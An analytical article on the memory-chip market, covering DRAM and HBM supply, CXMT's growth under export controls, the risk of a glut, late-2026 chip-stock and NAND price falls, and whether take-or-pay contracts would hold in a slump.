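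The new plant could still affect DDR5 supply. If packaging limits how much HBM Samsung can make, the plant will let the company move more wafers to HBM, leaving fewer for other products. Better stacking would have the opposite effect. If the success rate per layer rose from 98% to 99%, Samsung would need about 11% fewer dies for the same number of 12-die stacks. At 250,000 HBM wafers a month, that would free about 28,000 for DDR5. This would require Samsung to keep its HBM output constant, but it plans to more than double its HBM4 and HBM4E shipments in 2027.

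### What Chinese makers can add

Goldman assumes that CXMT's bit output will grow by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. CXMT has about 9% of DRAM revenue. If its share of bits is similar in 2026, it will add about 3.2% of 2026 world output in 2027 and another 3.9% in 2028. The 2027 increase would be about a seventh of the industry's growth that year, if total supply grows by the 20–25% that Cailian Press gave as the upper limit.

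This is too little to end a severe shortage, but it matters a good deal in a market that is 5% short. It also helps buyers who never use CXMT, because when a Chinese phone maker switches to CXMT, Samsung can sell other customers the memory that the phone maker would have bought. American restrictions on buying Chinese chips limit who can get the cheaper supply, but they don't cancel its effect on world prices.

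Export controls limit how fast CXMT can improve. The United States has restricted sales of equipment for advanced DRAM since October 2022. In December 2024 it widened the definition of advanced DRAM, basing it on memory cell size, bits per square millimetre and the number of TSVs per die. CXMT also can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in a single step. It can make modern memory without them, as Micron did through its 1-beta generation, but each further reduction in size takes more steps and wastes more dies.

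CXMT hopes to get around part of this problem with a smaller memory cell. A standard DRAM cell takes up 6F², where F is the smallest feature a process can print. CXMT is working on a 4F² cell, which stands the transistor upright and would be a third smaller at the same F. 第一财经 reported that Micron studied the idea for 20 years and that its president sees no practical benefit in it. If Micron is right, CXMT will have to grow mainly by processing more wafers, which requires more of the equipment that the controls restrict.

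Cloud companies test a new supplier's server memory for months because one faulty module can bring down a machine that serves many users. CXMT has passed such tests with phone makers, but its HBM is well behind. Goldman expects CXMT to start supplying HBM2E and HBM3 in 2027, when the Korean makers will be supplying HBM4 and HBM4E, and to have 6% of the HBM market in 2028.

CXMT's HBM will also take up wafers that could otherwise make DDR5. If its 6% share of HBM is measured in bits and HBM makes up 13% of all DRAM, CXMT's HBM would be about 0.8% of the world's DRAM. At a trade ratio of three, CXMT would give up DDR5 equal to 2.3% of world DRAM output. A successful move into HBM would therefore cancel much of a year's growth in its conventional memory.

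The other Chinese makers matter less for now. Fujian Jinhua makes older DRAM and has faced American export restrictions since 2018. YMTC, China's main NAND maker, has reportedly considered entering DRAM, but would have to complete most of the steps above before selling any.

### The case for a glut

Wang wrote that by July 2026 investors were already asking whether record spending on AI data centers would end in an oversupply of DRAM. The makers are again expanding at the same time, and P5, Yongin and the second Boise fab should all be starting or increasing production in 2028. Three plants making 100,000 wafers a month each would eventually raise the industry's wafer capacity by about 17%. No company can avoid an oversupply by holding back alone, since it would lose sales to the other two and prices would fall anyway.

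Buyers could cut their orders without using any less memory. Suppose customers who normally keep eight weeks' stock have built it up to sixteen because they fear running out. When the fear passes, they use up the extra stock over 26 weeks. They buy only 18 weeks' worth in that time, so the makers' sales fall by 31%. Customers also stop double-ordering at about the same time. In the last glut, memory inventories reached 31 weeks in the first quarter of 2023 and returned to normal only in 2024, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*.

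Cloud companies are also using less memory per machine. Since the first half of 2026, they and server makers have moved some servers from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones, Swain reports. Goldman names such memory savings, together with data center delays, as the main risk to its forecast.

A fall in AI spending would push down conventional memory prices in two ways. Cloud companies would buy less DDR5, and makers could produce more of it on spare HBM lines, whose use for HBM had worsened the shortage. If HBM takes 30% of wafers and demand for it falls by a third, ten of every 100 wafers can return to conventional DRAM, raising its output from 70 units to 80, or by 14%. In the simple model used earlier for the price rise, that alone would cut prices by about three quarters. The real drop would surely be smaller, because people would buy more memory as it got cheaper,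 but the added output would still make a slump worse.

Sigmaintell expects growth through 2028 and a possible pullback only in 2029, as AI applications change what customers need (Chiang, 2026). The case for an eventual glut is therefore stronger than the case for any particular year.

### Chip shares and NAND prices turn

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Technology shares had their worst day in a year on November 5, as investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending, whether that spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

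Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November, and by November 20 the company's shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Media reports relayed in Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) described a US investigation of the company's accounting. The shares jumped more than 30% when Huang returned on November 23 and fell about 8% the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026). These moves left the shares about 15% below their level at the end of October.

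Samsung's shares closed at 177,500 won on November 23, their lowest since March, and SK hynix's closed at their lowest since April, 김 reported. Goldman cut its price target by 30% for Samsung and 43% for SK hynix but still recommended buying both. It calculated that the share prices already reflected no growth in cloud companies' investment in 2028 and memory prices 40% below its earlier forecast.

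These falls are weak evidence about demand for memory. Nvidia's quarterly results were strong, and much of the November drop came from doubts about its management and accounts. Investors also still had some interest in AI. On November 19, when the main US indexes each fell about 2%, the AI company Anthropic's newly listed shares closed about 17% above their offer price, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*.

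Buyers told TrendForce that DRAM purchases slowed slightly in the fourth quarter because of worries about US policy on data centers, a possible change in how Nvidia helps finance neoclouds (smaller firms that rent out AI computing), and where advanced chips could be sold, 第一财经 reported.

NAND spot prices have already started to fall. In July TrendForce did not expect NAND supply to loosen until the second half of 2027, according to Yicai's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026). By early November, after about 18 months of gains, suppliers were saying that prices could not rise any further, according to Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*. Prices then fell 20% in two weeks, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). Now Finance's *晶片丨研究機構料NAND價格明年首季開始回落* specifies that this drop was in the spot market.

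TrendForce now forecasts that NAND contract prices will fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and that the decline will spread to every product in the second. By the fourth quarter, it expects average prices to be 20–25% lower than a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026). That would require prices to fall about 7% in each of the last three quarters.

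According to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026), the forecast changed mainly because Chinese cloud companies cut their SSD orders by more than American companies increased theirs. The Chinese companies couldn't get enough GPUs and had too much stock, 권 reported. A company without GPUs for its next data center has no reason to buy the drives yet. Supply was also growing, and TrendForce expects makers to invest 26.7% more in NAND in 2027 and to produce 25–30% more bits.

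### Why DRAM may hold up longer

When Chinese cloud companies also dropped some orders for server DRAM, North American companies bought the supply. This is the best evidence that DRAM is in a different position from NAND, because both faced similar order cuts in the same quarter. HBM also keeps taking wafers from conventional DRAM, while nothing comparable takes production lines from NAND.

Supply growth explains less of the difference between DRAM and NAND. The upper estimate for DRAM, 20–25% more bits in 2027, is not far below the forecast for NAND. DRAM prices therefore depend on American cloud companies continuing to absorb a large increase in supply. TrendForce bases its demand forecast on their spending growing by half in 2027. NAND makers can also convert some lines to DRAM, as they did in early 2026, and falling NAND prices give them a reason to do it again.

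Memory makers also respond that customers have prepaid. Samsung's five-year contracts may secure its own sales, but they evidently don't stop market prices from falling. The contracts cover NAND too, and the NAND forecast worsened within four months of their announcement.

### Would the contracts hold in a slump?

Goldman estimated that customers would gain much by defaulting only if conventional DRAM cost 32–54% less over the next two years than in its main forecast. If the average price in 2026 is 100, Goldman forecasts 132 for 2027 and 107 for 2028. A price 32–54% below the 2028 forecast would be 49–73, which is 45–63% below the forecast 2027 average.

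Prices fell by about that much in both of the last two slumps. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip dropped by roughly two thirds each time, from about $8.20 in September 2018 to about $2.80 at the end of 2019, and from about $4.10 in mid-2021 to $1.30 in September 2023. Annual averages fall less than that from peak to trough, but a slump like either of these would at least bring Samsung's customers close to Goldman's threshold.

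Goldman also thinks that in a slump, Samsung would lose relatively little more if customers defaulted than if they all kept their contracts. Even in Goldman's severe scenario, Samsung has a 35% operating margin in 2028. This is good news for shareholders, but the small loss from defaults also suggests that the contracts wouldn't protect Samsung much.

Earlier memory agreements held when their terms were easy for the buyer to meet. In 2005 Apple prepaid $1.25 billion to five makers, including Samsung, Hynix and Micron, for NAND through 2010. NAND prices collapsed during those years, but Apple kept buying because it needed the chips for iPods and iPhones and the prices it paid could follow the market. Micron later relied on looser agreements on annual volumes, which it told investors in May 2022 covered more than three quarters of its revenue. Its revenue halved in the next fiscal year as customers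 bought less and prices fell.

Micron's new contracts are stricter. It has signed 26, with $32 billion of prepayments and other financial commitments. They contain take-or-pay clauses, which require customers to pay for the agreed quantity even if they don't want the chips. Mehrotra argues that customers won't easily back out of them. Some of the contracts have fixed prices or price ranges and others don't set prices at all, 张 reports. The $32 billion is still less than Micron's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $40 billion, even though the contracts cover several years.

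In the solar industry, such clauses did not always get suppliers paid in full. Around 2008, polysilicon, the refined silicon in solar cells, was so scarce that its spot price passed $400 a kilogram. Panel makers paid large deposits and signed take-or-pay contracts, some lasting ten years or more. New plants then opened, and by the end of 2012 the price was below $20. Suntech, a Chinese panel maker, paid to get out of its contract with the wafer supplier MEMC in 2011. The American producer Hemlock sued a subsidiary of Germany's SolarWorld and won almost $800 million in 2016, but SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year, before Hemlock could collect most of it.

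The comparison with polysilicon is imperfect, and partly reassuring for Samsung. Polysilicon prices fell much further than DRAM prices usually do, and many of the solar contracts had fixed prices. Amazon or Google could pay for memory they didn't need, and a court could make them. Neoclouds and AI start-ups look more like the solar panel makers, because a slump that made them want to leave their contracts would also leave them short of money.

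With large customers, renegotiation seems more likely than a lawsuit. A cloud company might ask to take 30% less memory in 2028 in return for extending its contract by a year. If Samsung agreed in order to keep the customer, it would have to sell the leftover memory on the open market, where prices would already be falling.
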